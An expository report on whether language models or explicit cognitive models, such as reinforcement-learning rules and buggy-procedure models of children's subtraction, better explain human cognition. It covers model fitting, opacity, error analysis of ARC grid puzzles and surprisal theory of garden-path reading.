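# Language Models and Explicit Cognitive Models as Explanations of Human Cognition

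## What is a cognitive model, and what makes one explicit or opaque?

A cognitive model is a formal model, usually a computer program, that represents how people perform a mental task such as recognising a word, recalling a list or choosing between two gambles. Cognitive science, the study of the mind across psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, has relied on such models since it took shape in the 1950s. For most of that time the models were fairly small. A researcher wrote down some rules, gave each a psychological meaning, and checked whether the program behaved as people do. In recent years researchers have also begun to use language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Some of these networks now predict human behaviour better than the older models, but nobody can yet tell how they do it by inspecting them.

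In this report, "explicit" and "opaque" refer to that difference. An explicit model's parts, rules and parameters are all written down, each with a stated psychological meaning. Researchers can run and inspect an opaque model, but nobody can yet state its relevant steps in understandable terms.

Researchers write a theory of memory as a program, rather than as prose, mostly because prose can hide ambiguities and missing steps. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) gives the usual reasons: a model makes a theory concrete, which removes ambiguities and yields predictions that an experiment can test. Lewis (1999), in *Cognitive modeling, symbolic*, adds a requirement that doesn't apply to verbal theories, that the program must actually perform the task. If the theorist has left out a step, the program will not run, whereas a reader of the prose may never notice the gap.

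### A learner with two parameters

In a common experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and tries to earn as much as possible. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses this task to introduce modelling, with one machine paying out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%.

One of the simplest models of the task is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which two psychologists published in 1972 to describe conditioning. The model keeps a running value for each machine, roughly "how good I expect this one to be", and corrects it after every play:

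new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the person got minus the reward they expected. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and a machine with a value of 0.5 pays out a reward of 1. The prediction error is 0.5, so the value rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 0.6. If the same machine then pays nothing, the prediction error is −0.6 and the value falls by 0.12, to 0.48.

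Values alone do not produce choices, so the model needs another rule. The usual one is softmax, which turns values into probabilities. With two options, the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−sensitivity × (value of A − value of B)))

If the sensitivity is 3 and the two machines are valued at 0.6 and 0.5, the probability of choosing the higher-valued machine is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 0.57. The model therefore picks the other machine about 43% of the time.

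Each parameter is meant to describe something about the person. The learning rate is how much weight the person gives the latest outcome. At 0 the person ignores experience, and at 1 remembers only the last payout. The sensitivity is how closely choices follow values. At 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high settings the person always takes the option that looks better, even if only slightly.

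These interpretations are hypotheses, and some are less certain than the equations make them look. Wilson and Collins allow that someone who picks the worse machine may be making a mistake or deliberately exploring, and the sensitivity parameter covers both. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* treats the same parameter simply as decision noise. Even the starting value carries a psychological assumption. Wilson and Collins start at zero. *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, a study in which participants imagined encounters with people they knew, starts at 0.5, on the grounds that participants felt roughly neutral about those people beforehand. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and the model is explicit because a critic can point to the one that is.

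### Fitting a model and comparing it with rivals

Researchers estimate a participant's learning rate and sensitivity from the participant's choices. For any setting of these parameters, the model assigns a probability to each choice the person made. The product of those probabilities is the likelihood. With hundreds of choices, this product can be too small for a computer to store, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In the example above, choosing the better machine adds log(0.57), about −0.55, to the total, and choosing the other adds log(0.43), about −0.85. The computer then searches for the parameter values that bring the total as close to zero as possible.

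Extra parameters nearly always improve a model's fit, meaning how closely its predictions match observed behaviour, so fit alone is not enough to choose between models. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a "model" with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person did, which fits the data perfectly but cannot predict new choices. The cleanest safeguard is held-out prediction, which means fitting the parameters on some of the data and scoring the model on the rest. This is not always practical, because there may be too few choices or each choice may depend on earlier ones.

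The alternative is to penalise models for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the best log-likelihood, and lower is better. Suppose a participant makes 100 choices. A coin-flipping model with no parameters has a log-likelihood of −69.3 and an AIC of 138.6. If the Rescorla-Wagner learner, with two parameters, reaches −60, its AIC is 124, so it is preferred. Suppose another model adds a tendency to repeat earlier choices, which takes two more parameters, and reaches −59. It fits better than the plain learner, but its AIC is 126, so the plain learner is still preferred. A related score, the Bayesian information criterion, replaces the penalty of 2 per parameter with the logarithm of the number of choices, here about 4.6, and so favours small models more strongly.

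Choices are convenient data because the model's output is already a probability of choosing. Other data require an assumption that connects the model's output to the human measurement, which Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call a linking hypothesis in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. For example, a model of reading might produce a difficulty score for each word, and the researcher must then assume how that score relates to reading time. For language models the usual score is surprisal, which is high when a word is unlikely given the preceding words. A model of memory might be tested on whether it makes the mistakes people make, such as swapping neighbouring items in a list. Shah and colleagues point out that a strong fit under one linking hypothesis may weaken or disappear under another, so a good fit always depends on both the model and the linking hypothesis.

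Researchers also ask whether the data could have revealed the right model or parameter values, which they call identifiability. After a single rewarded play, a learning rate of 0.8 with a sensitivity of 3 gives the same choice probability, about 0.77, as a learning rate of 0.2 with a sensitivity of 12. One unrewarded play on the same machine separates them, because the fast learner now picks it with probability 0.28 and the slow one with probability 0.44. Long and varied experiments include many plays that separate such alternatives, but not always enough. The standard check is to simulate data from a known model and see whether the fitting procedure recovers it. Wilson and Collins did this for five models of the slot-machine task, with 1,000 choices per simulated participant. When the simulated choices were noisy, the most complex model was the best fit to its own data only 30% of the time.

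A model with the best score can also fail to reproduce the behaviour under study. Wilson and Collins describe a demonstration by Palminteri and colleagues in which a simulated learner chose between two options, and the better option became the worse one partway through. A model that merely repeats recent choices fitted the learner's behaviour better than a model that responds to wins and losses. But reward has no effect on the repeating model, so when it generates choices on its own, it never makes the reversal that the experiment was about.

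### Language models put to the same use

Language models get their abilities from learning to predict what comes next in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Ladyman and Nefdt report in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

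The result is a base model, which continues text. Developers usually train it further, for example on people's ratings of its answers, to make it a useful assistant. A psychologist can also train it further on human behaviour. The best-known example is Centaur, a language model trained further on records from many psychology experiments. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, show how the slot-machine task can be written as text for such a model. The researchers write out the instructions in English, then describe each play in a sentence that states which machine the participant chose and how many points they received. The text stops just before the next choice, and the model's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B" are its prediction of that choice.

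Those are probabilities of the same choices that the Rescorla-Wagner learner predicts, so the two models can be compared by log-likelihood. AIC is of little help here because it is unclear which of the network's weights count as fitted to the choices, and counting all 70 billion would add 140 billion points to the score. Comparisons therefore rely on held-out data.

The two models also take different inputs. The Rescorla-Wagner learner receives a 1 or a 0 from a researcher, not the slot machine or the instructions. A language model receives much the same words as the participant. *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence* calls current AI models "stimulus-computable", meaning that they can work on stimuli similar to those people get, and considers this a real advance. It matters because people do a great deal of mental processing between reading the instructions and having a number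 to learn from, and the Rescorla-Wagner model leaves all of it out.

### Tool, stand-in or theory

Researchers use language models in at least three ways, and much confusion comes from presenting evidence for one use as evidence for another.

Scientists can use a language model as a tool without claiming anything about minds. Wulff and Mata describe work that used language models to place thousands of personality questionnaire items in a shared space of meaning, where overlapping scales appeared close together. In one demonstration, this reduced the number of supposed personality constructs by about 75%. If the groupings hold up, it hardly matters whether the network sorts questions as a person would.

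A language model used as a stand-in answers questions in place of human participants, often while playing the role of a particular kind of person. Its answers have to match the ones people would give, at least on the questions being studied. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, describes a philosophical disagreement over what else is required. Reliabilists accept a simulation nobody understands if it has a good record of accuracy. Their opponents reply that a flawed procedure can also produce correct results, so they want to know something about how the simulation works internally. The reliabilist position seems reasonable for questions close to those already checked, but it is weaker for new questions, where researchers would most like to save the cost of participants.

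When used as a theory, the model is a proposal about how people do the task. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) distinguishes this use, which investigates cognitive mechanisms, from simulating roles and personas. Frank's *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition* (2023) was an early statement of the idea that language models can serve as cognitive models. Wulff and Mata hold that predictive accuracy may be enough for a tool, but that interpretability is essential for a model offered as an explanation. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish explanatory models from "behavioral proxies", which reproduce what people do without identifying the mechanism that produces it. Ladyman and Nefdt disagree in part, arguing that many respectable scientific models represent no mechanism.

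### Marr's three levels

Part of that disagreement is about what kind of description people want. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr introduced terms for the different kinds, which he illustrated with examples such as a cash register.

The computational level describes what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that addition suits a shop because customers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and the form in which the machine holds its information. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of reading notes, gives the method taught in school, which is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. Another register could convert the prices to binary, use a different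 routine and produce the same receipt. The implementation level describes the physical machinery, such as wires and transistors. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) asked whether the levels were independent and answered "not really", though he thought the computational theory was fairly independent of the other two.

Many different procedures can produce the same behaviour, and this matters for psychology. Lewis says that an infinite number of programs can mimic any given behaviour. He therefore grades how closely a model matches a mind, from the weakest match, in inputs and outputs only, to the strongest, in which the model goes through the same intermediate steps as the person.

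The Rescorla-Wagner rule is an algorithmic-level claim about what quantity people store and how they update it, and it doesn't specify which neurons are involved. Developers of a language model understand the computational level best because they chose the training objective, and the objective alone can predict some odd behaviour. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Developers can also know the implementation, including every weight. They lack similar knowledge of the algorithm, because training produced it and, as Ku and colleagues note, it has no obvious location in the network.

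The participant and the network also differ at the top level. The participant at the slot machines is trying to win points, while a network with further training on such experiments is trained to predict the participant. A good solution to the prediction problem might contain a good solution to the problem of winning points, but it need not.

### What opacity is

Philosophers discussed this gap before language models existed. Paul Humphreys introduced the term epistemic opacity in the 2000s for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time, so a model can be opaque to a student but clear to its designer, or opaque today but clear in ten years. The philosopher Claus Beisbart treats opacity as a matter of degree. On his account,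 a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

"We can't see inside" can mean three different things, and a researcher may have one kind of access without the others.

The most basic kind of openness is access to a model's weights. Many commercial models are closed, so researchers can enter text and read the output but cannot inspect the network. Researchers can download open-weight models, and what Wulff and Mata call fully open models also come with information about the training text. With the weights, a researcher can repeat every calculation that led to an answer, which psychologists cannot do with a human participant.

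To describe a language model's computation as a procedure that people can follow, researchers must find out which groups of operations work together and what they accomplish. A list of the model's billions of multiplications does not provide this, just as a record of every voltage in a cash register does not provide the procedure "add the right-hand digits and carry". Researchers have managed to describe some small parts of the computation. For example, components called induction heads search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

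Describing a model in psychological terms requires a further step. "Find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next" clearly describes a computation, but only evidence about people can show whether it also describes human memory. Shah and colleagues warn that layers, attention heads and activation patterns do not map cleanly onto constructs such as working memory or parsing strategy. The difference between the numbers, the rule, and the claim about what the rule stands for is easy to miss in the Rescorla-Wagner learner, because its author supplied all three at once.

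A model's opacity depends less on its size than one might expect. Humphreys wrote about the "inscrutability of the hidden units" of neural networks in 2004, when networks were tiny by present standards. A network with ten internal units, trained to predict choices between two slot machines, has about 150 weights. They would fit on one printed page, but a reader could not tell from the page which of them, if any, corresponds to a learning rate.

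Large symbolic programs have the opposite problem. Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, fixed sets of mechanisms within which researchers build models of many different tasks. Their models consist largely of production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action ("if the goal is to add and there is a carry, add one"). The rules do not run in a preset order. As Lewis explains, a rule may fire whenever the contents of working memory satisfy its condition, so the course of events emerges only as the program runs. With enough rules, even the author may not foresee what the model will do. Some of the code is also there only to make the program work and is not part of the theory. But when the model does something unexpected, the author can stop the run and look up which rule fired and what was in working memory at the time.

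## How does an explicit model let scientists trace an error to its source?

The main argument for explicit models rests on a researcher's ability to stop a program and look up the rule that produced a mistake. According to this argument, an explicit model has separable parts, and researchers can test the claim each part represents independently of the rest. When the model's behavior differs from people's, these tests point to the part responsible. Because every part stands for something in the mind, a change that fixes the model is also a new hypothesis about the mind.

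Suppose the slot-machine learner predicts that people will abandon a machine after two losses, but they stay with it for five. The fault could lie in the rule that updates the model's values or in the rule that turns those values into choices. To find out, a researcher can ask participants after each play how much they expect each machine to pay. If their expectations fall as fast as the model's values, the updating rule is probably sound and the choice rule is more likely to be wrong. The researcher might then add a tendency to repeat the last choice. If people do have this tendency, they should also repeat choices outside the experiment, when no money is at stake.

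This kind of work is called error analysis. Scientists look at where a model makes mistakes, or behaves differently from people, to find which part of the model is responsible. The best-known example involves children's arithmetic.

### Bugs in children's subtraction

A child answers 52 − 37 = 25 and 81 − 46 = 45. The right answers are 15 and 35. One altered rule reproduces both mistakes, which a teacher might put down to carelessness. In each column, the child subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. In the first problem, 7 − 2 gives 5 and 5 − 3 gives 2.

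In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built computer models of such errors. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) divides subtraction into sub-procedures, such as setting out the problem, moving from column to column, borrowing, and looking up a subtraction fact. The program stored a correct version of each sub-procedure and faulty versions, called bugs. When a bug replaced the correct version, the program gave the answers that a child with that misconception would give. For 15,300 − 9,522, where the answer is 5,778, the smaller-from-larger bug gives 14,222, and other bugs give about twenty other wrong answers. To diagnose a child, the program tries bugs and combinations of bugs until it finds some that reproduce the child's answers.

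For much of the school year, one boy's teacher thought his arithmetic was random. Brown and colleagues found that whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. When a word problem required him to add 2,975 and 1,828, he answered 3,191. In the ones column, 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1. In the tens column, 7 + 2 is 9, which he got right. In the hundreds column, 9 + 8 is 17, so he wrote 1. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, working out 8 × 6 = 48 and writing down the 4. In the model, addition and multiplication share a single sub-procedure for carrying, so one bug explains what had looked like three separate weaknesses.

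In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) aimed to explain why a student makes a mistake, not just identify it. They tried their system on 1,300 schoolchildren and 20,000 test items. Researchers still use the approach. *MalruleLib* (2026) turns misconceptions from the education literature into programs that reproduce a student's faulty working step by step.

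A bug describes what a child does but doesn't explain how the child came to do it. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, wrote that if a student makes no careless slips, the buggy procedure matches the student's answers digit for digit, yet bugs are "only a notation for systematic errors and not an explanation". In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) had already proposed that these errors arise when a child who has learned only part of a procedure reaches a step he or she cannot carry out, which they called an impasse. A child taking a test can't ask for help, so the child gets past the impasse by improvising what they called a repair.

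VanLehn works through the problem 365 − 109. American textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, in which the next column to the left is also the leftmost column. A child who has learned to borrow from a column that fits both descriptions will get stuck on a three-column problem, because no column does. The child might borrow from the leftmost column, which gives 166, or from the next column, which gives the correct answer, 256. Or the child might leave both columns unchanged, which gives 266. The same gap in knowledge can therefore lead to two different bugs or to the correct answer.

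If this is right, a child should sometimes switch among these answers, even within one test. VanLehn reproduces a test paper on which a child did so. Brown and VanLehn had first assumed that children's bugs were as stable as software bugs, and they describe their reaction to signs of switching as "shock and disbelief". By then, the work on errors had produced a claim about how children learn that predicted this switching, which a list of separate bugs gave no reason to expect.

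### Removing and replacing parts

To find out how much of a model's error each part causes, researchers can remove or disable a part and measure how much worse the model gets (ablation). They can also replace a part with a better one, often one that is always right, and measure how much the model improves (substitution).

Suppose a model that answers questions about a story has two parts. One finds the relevant sentence and succeeds 90% of the time. The other works out the answer from that sentence and succeeds 80% of the time. If the parts succeed independently and the model needs both, it answers 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of questions correctly. A perfect finder would raise the score by 8 points to 80%, and a perfect answerer would raise it by 18 points to 90%, so the answerer is the part to work on. Ablation would be less informative, because removing either part would drop the score to zero. That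 would show that the model needs both parts, but not which is weaker.

The two losses add up to 26 points, but the model falls 28 points short of a perfect score. The other 2 points come from questions on which both parts fail (0.1 × 0.2), so replacing only one part can't fix them.

A cognitive model is scored on how closely it agrees with people, so replacing one of its parts with a perfect version may be the wrong test. If people often pick the wrong sentence, a part that always finds the right one will make the model less like them. A better test would be to record which sentences people pick and pass those to the second part.

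In practice, parts seldom fail independently. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested a system that captions photographs by substituting corrected outputs for those of its parts. The system had clearly separate parts, though it was not a model of the mind. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, an older, simpler kind of language model turned the words into 500 possible captions, and a reranker picked the best one. Paid online workers corrected each part's output by hand, and the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected output.

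| Part corrected | Captions rated satisfactory |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the reranker, so they learned something from the exercise. But individual mistakes were often hard to blame on a single component, as *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) shows with the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", produced for a picture with no blender in it. The detector had output the word "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score.

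One part's error can also offset another's, so correcting it can make the result worse. In another photograph, of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the word, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Across all 1,000 images, correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

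Nushi and colleagues reply that researchers should correct parts in combination as well as one at a time. If two parts are entangled, correcting either one alone may help little, while correcting both helps a lot. Testing every combination is practical for three parts, which have eight combinations, but much harder for ten, which have 1,024. With this method, the researcher may trace the error to how two parts work together rather than to either part alone, which is still specific enough to act on.

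Children's bugs also interact. Brown and VanLehn found that some pairs of bugs occurred together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. One of these bugs was answering 0 − 7 with 7. They tentatively suggested that a child discovers that you can't take one from zero and overgeneralises, concluding that you can't borrow for a column with zero on top either. The child would then have to improvise in both situations, producing two bugs.

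### Wrong answers to grid puzzles

Subtraction is easy to decompose because schools already teach it as a written procedure. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, applied the same idea to a task that nobody teaches. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. People make too many different errors for researchers to write out every faulty rule by hand.

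LeGris and colleagues started with a correct program for each puzzle, written in a small programming language with 160 operations on grids. They showed a language model the puzzle, the correct program and one person's wrong answer, and told it to edit the program to produce that answer. The model made fifteen attempts for each error, with a limit of two, four or eight edited lines. The researchers then ran each edited program and kept it as a possible explanation of the error only if its output matched the person's grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in grids of ten cells or more.

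The researchers took human answers from an existing collection and removed blank grids, copied grids and near misses that looked like slips of the mouse, which left 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people. The edited programs reproduced 49.1% of these attempts, with fewer than three lines changed on average. In the puzzle with the least common shape, the most frequent mistake fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

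To test whether a mechanical search would do as well as the language model, the researchers tried every possible single-line change to the 400 programs that a human had written, more than 16 million changes in all. These reproduced 25.8% of the errors on those puzzles, while the language model's edits reproduced 52.5%. The comparison is uneven because the language model could change up to eight lines, and an exhaustive search at that depth would involve far too many programs to run. But with only fifteen attempts per error, the language model recovered 89% of the matching programs that the single-line search had found.

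The programs that matched errors were also shorter than the correct ones, by 19.1% on average for the puzzles with human-written programs. This suggests that people tend to adopt rules that are too simple. However, the method itself favours short programs, because an edit can replace a line but not add one, and the researchers delete any line that no longer affects the output. To control for this, they ran the same procedure with the correct answer in place of the wrong one. The resulting programs were only 5.2% shorter, so 13.9 percentage points of the shortening are associated with the errors. On the other puzzles the difference was 21.5 points. The control doesn't correct for errors that the method misses. As LeGris and colleagues acknowledge, when a person invents a rule more complicated than the right one, the resulting error is likely to be in the half that the method leaves unexplained.

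About a fifth of the reproduced errors match rules that work for only some of the examples. On the puzzles with human-written programs, 41% of these partial rules worked for the example or examples shown first, and 17% worked for those shown last. People may test a rule against the examples in order and stop once it seems good enough. Or puzzle designers may put the simplest examples first, in which case a rule that ignores a later complication would work for the early ones anyway.

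The researchers then analysed the errors of two language models in the same way: Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second at three levels of reasoning effort. Edited programs reproduced between 51.5% and 62.8% of the models' errors. These programs were shorter than the controls, by 11.9% for the most accurate model and 29.3% for the least accurate setting. For both people and models, the most common mistake was applying the right operation based on the wrong feature, such as position instead of frequency. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) had found a sharper contrast, describing many human mistakes as near misses or obvious carelessness, and those of GPT-4 and other programs of the time as harder to categorise.

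Even so, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Each model's success rates correlated with human success rates at only 0.30 to 0.34, while correlations among the models ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. A classifier that used only information about which operations had changed could tell a machine error from a human error on the same puzzle about two-thirds of the time. It did not do reliably better than chance on errors from the models that were more accurate than people.

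None of this traces a language model's error to a part of the language model itself. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that such models acquire their abilities without anyone first dividing the task into parts. Researchers can still sort the mistakes by analysing the text of the models' answers, as *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) does for 83 models. But a researcher who learns that a network attends to position instead of frequency has no line of code to inspect. The edited program is an explicit model of the network's behaviour, and the researcher can examine the program's parts, but the network itself remains opaque.

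### When several rules fit the same answer

LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs for each human error they could reproduce. Identifiability is again a problem, because different rules can produce the same error, just as different parameter values can produce the same behavior.

To see how much this matters, they altered programs to create 148 errors whose source they knew, then ran the method on them. With up to three edits allowed, the method found a program that reproduced the error in all but one case, but it found the exact program they had planted only about two-thirds of the time. When it found a different program, a language model that sorted the programs by type of mistake still chose the right type in 57% of cases. Figures such as the share of errors based on the wrong feature are therefore less certain than the rate of matching grids suggests.

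The child's subtraction has the same weakness, because the answers 25 and 45 also fit a child who adds ten to the top digit but forgets to take one from the next column. In the first problem this gives 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2, and in the second 11 − 6 = 5 and 8 − 4 = 4. Both bugs give the same answers because the ones digits happen to differ by exactly five in both problems. A third problem, 62 − 38, distinguishes the two bugs. A child who takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 36, and one who forgets to reduce the next column will answer 34.

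Defenders of explicit models can reply that this kind of ambiguity is a reason to ask better questions. Explicit rules make such questions easy to find, because a computer can run both rules on many problems until they disagree. Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY, in which teachers question a simulated pupil to work out its rule. One team, shown 17 + 5 = 13, tried a few similar problems and decided that the pupil was adding the two digits of each column's total, so that 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. On 21 + 39 their rule gives 51, but the pupil answered 15. The pupil's answers fit a simpler rule, adding up all the digits in the problem.

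*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) uses eight subtraction problems to test whether AI systems can diagnose a pupil's error. The smaller-from-larger rule reproduces all eight answers. The two correct answers are also evidence for the rule, because they are on the only problems that need no borrowing, a pattern carelessness would not explain. Three of the wrong answers involve no zeros, so difficulty with zeros can't explain the pattern either. For algebra, *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proposes asking a follow-up question whenever one could distinguish between two candidate rules, but adds that even this would not establish that a rule reflects the pupil's reasoning.

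The caution is justified because, as Lewis pointed out, programs can differ in their steps and still behave identically, so collecting more answers won't distinguish them. Researchers need other evidence, such as timing, to identify the steps. Brown and VanLehn expected children to pause where, according to their theory, the child gets stuck and has to improvise, and they had equipment built to record these pauses. LeGris and colleagues likewise say that their programs represent the rule a person may have applied, not how the person arrived at it, and suggest using response times and eye-tracking in further work.

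### When the parts are the wrong ones

All these diagnoses start with a correct procedure, which the researchers supply, and treat the error as a small departure from it. If people do the task very differently, the departures may reflect the researchers' choice of procedure more than how people actually do the task.

The ARC study is open to this objection. A programmer can write the same rule in many ways, and the number of edits and the amount of shortening depend on which version the search starts from. The programming language was also designed for the puzzles, and some of its operations, such as converting one type of data into another, have no obvious counterpart in thought. LeGris and colleagues answer that the human-written programs predate their study and that the main results also held on 361 other puzzles, for which a language model wrote the correct programs. That helps, but the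 model used the same programming language and was given five of the human-written programs as examples. Repeating the analysis with correct programs in a different programming language, with different operations, would be a stronger test.

Young and O'Shea (1981) modelled children's subtraction as a set of condition-action rules and produced errors by omitting rules or adding rules from other arithmetical tasks. Excluding misremembered number facts, their model accounted for about two-thirds of the errors ten-year-olds made in more than 1,500 problems. They also offered a simpler interpretation of the errors that Brown and Burton had analysed. Two ways of dividing the skill into parts can therefore account for much of the same data, so a good fit does not show which division, if either, corresponds to what children do.

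Brown and VanLehn conceded that the catalogue of bugs was an ad hoc theory "by design", since they had described the bugs in the most flexible language they could find. A researcher using such a language can reproduce almost any error by choosing the right edit. Repair Theory was meant to remove some of that freedom. It had to generate the bugs that children have without generating what they called star-bugs, procedures so absurd that experts agree no child would follow them.

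The theory did only moderately well by this standard, generating 22 of the 89 subtraction bugs then on record. Brown and VanLehn could raise the number to 43 by adding nine conditions under which a child gets stuck, but they had picked those conditions to fit the data, so they left them out of the theory. An explicit model doesn't prevent theorists from keeping such additions, but it lets readers see them and take them into account when judging the fit.

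The errors that no rule reproduces are harder to interpret. Orey and Burton (1992) noted in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs for diagnosing subtraction had failed on about half of the children they analysed. The ARC programs similarly leave about half of the errors unexplained. Some of these children may have been careless, and some may have switched bugs partway through the test, as Repair Theory predicts. Others may have been following a consistent method that the programs could not express. Defenders can point out that researchers can test a rival decomposition on these cases, and that they have good reason to prefer it if it reproduces the errors without also generating absurd procedures.

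## What do a language model's errors about human reading reveal?

Researchers have compared language models with people most closely on sentence reading. Reading suits the comparison because a text contains thousands of words, and for each one researchers can get a probability from the model and a reading time from the person. When the two disagree, researchers want to know which part of the explanation is wrong, as Brown and Burton did with children's subtraction. A language model has no list of rules to check, so they have had to find other ways to trace its errors.

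### From probabilities to reading times

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits.

According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, the time people need to process a word increases linearly with its surprisal. Levy showed that a word's surprisal equals how much it changes a reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure. In the strongest version of the theory, ambiguity and complicated grammar slow readers down only by making words less predictable.

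To test this, researchers need a probability for every word. They used to ask people to guess the next word and count how many chose each one. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method cannot measure low probabilities, which matter a great deal to the theory. Under the theory, an increase from 0.0001 to 0.0099 should save a reader as much time as an increase from 0.01 to 0.99, because both are 99-fold. But people would guess a word with a probability of 0.0001 only about once in 10,000 attempts. Language models can estimate such low probabilities directly.

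Researchers also need to know how much longer people take to read a word for each extra bit of surprisal. They record reading times for ordinary sentences and use regression to separate the effect of a word's surprisal from those of its length, frequency and position. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified figure of 2 milliseconds per bit for GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. At that rate, people should take 8 milliseconds longer to read a word with a surprisal of 6 bits than one with a surprisal of 2.

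Surprisal theory has done well on ordinary text. In 2023, Wilcox and colleagues found the expected correlation between surprisal and reading times across eleven languages. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, credits Shain and colleagues with large-scale evidence that a straight line fits this relationship better than the alternatives. Language models' surprisal also predicts reading times better than people's guesses about the next word do.

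Ordinary text is a fairly easy test, though. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) found that length, frequency and position alone explained much of the variation between words in ordinary sentences, and that adding surprisal did not substantially improve the predictions.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

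Theories of reading differ most on sentences that are rare in ordinary text, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Most readers first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb. The word "remained" rules this out, and the sentence actually means that the girl remained calm after someone fed her the lamb. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening misleads readers. The version "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm" is unambiguous. The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend on "remained" and the next few words in the ambiguous version, compared with the unambiguous one.

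Huang and colleagues measured this effect in 2,000 people, who read by pressing a key that revealed the next word and replaced the previous one with dashes. Each participant read 92 sentences, with only four in each experimental condition so that they would not get used to any one construction. The researchers estimated how much reading time each bit of surprisal added in the ordinary sentences, then applied that rate to the garden-path sentences. If surprisal fully explains the effect, the rate should be the same for both.

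For sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, GPT-2's surprisal over the three critical words was about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. At 2 milliseconds per bit, this predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, but the actual delay was more than 300 milliseconds.

The models also failed to predict which garden paths were hardest. At the word after "remained", the delay averaged 202 milliseconds for this construction, 150 for sentences like "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", and 64 for sentences like "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm". GPT-2 and an older type of network predicted similar delays for all three. Increasing the predicted delay per bit would not fix this, because it would lengthen all three predictions by the same proportion.

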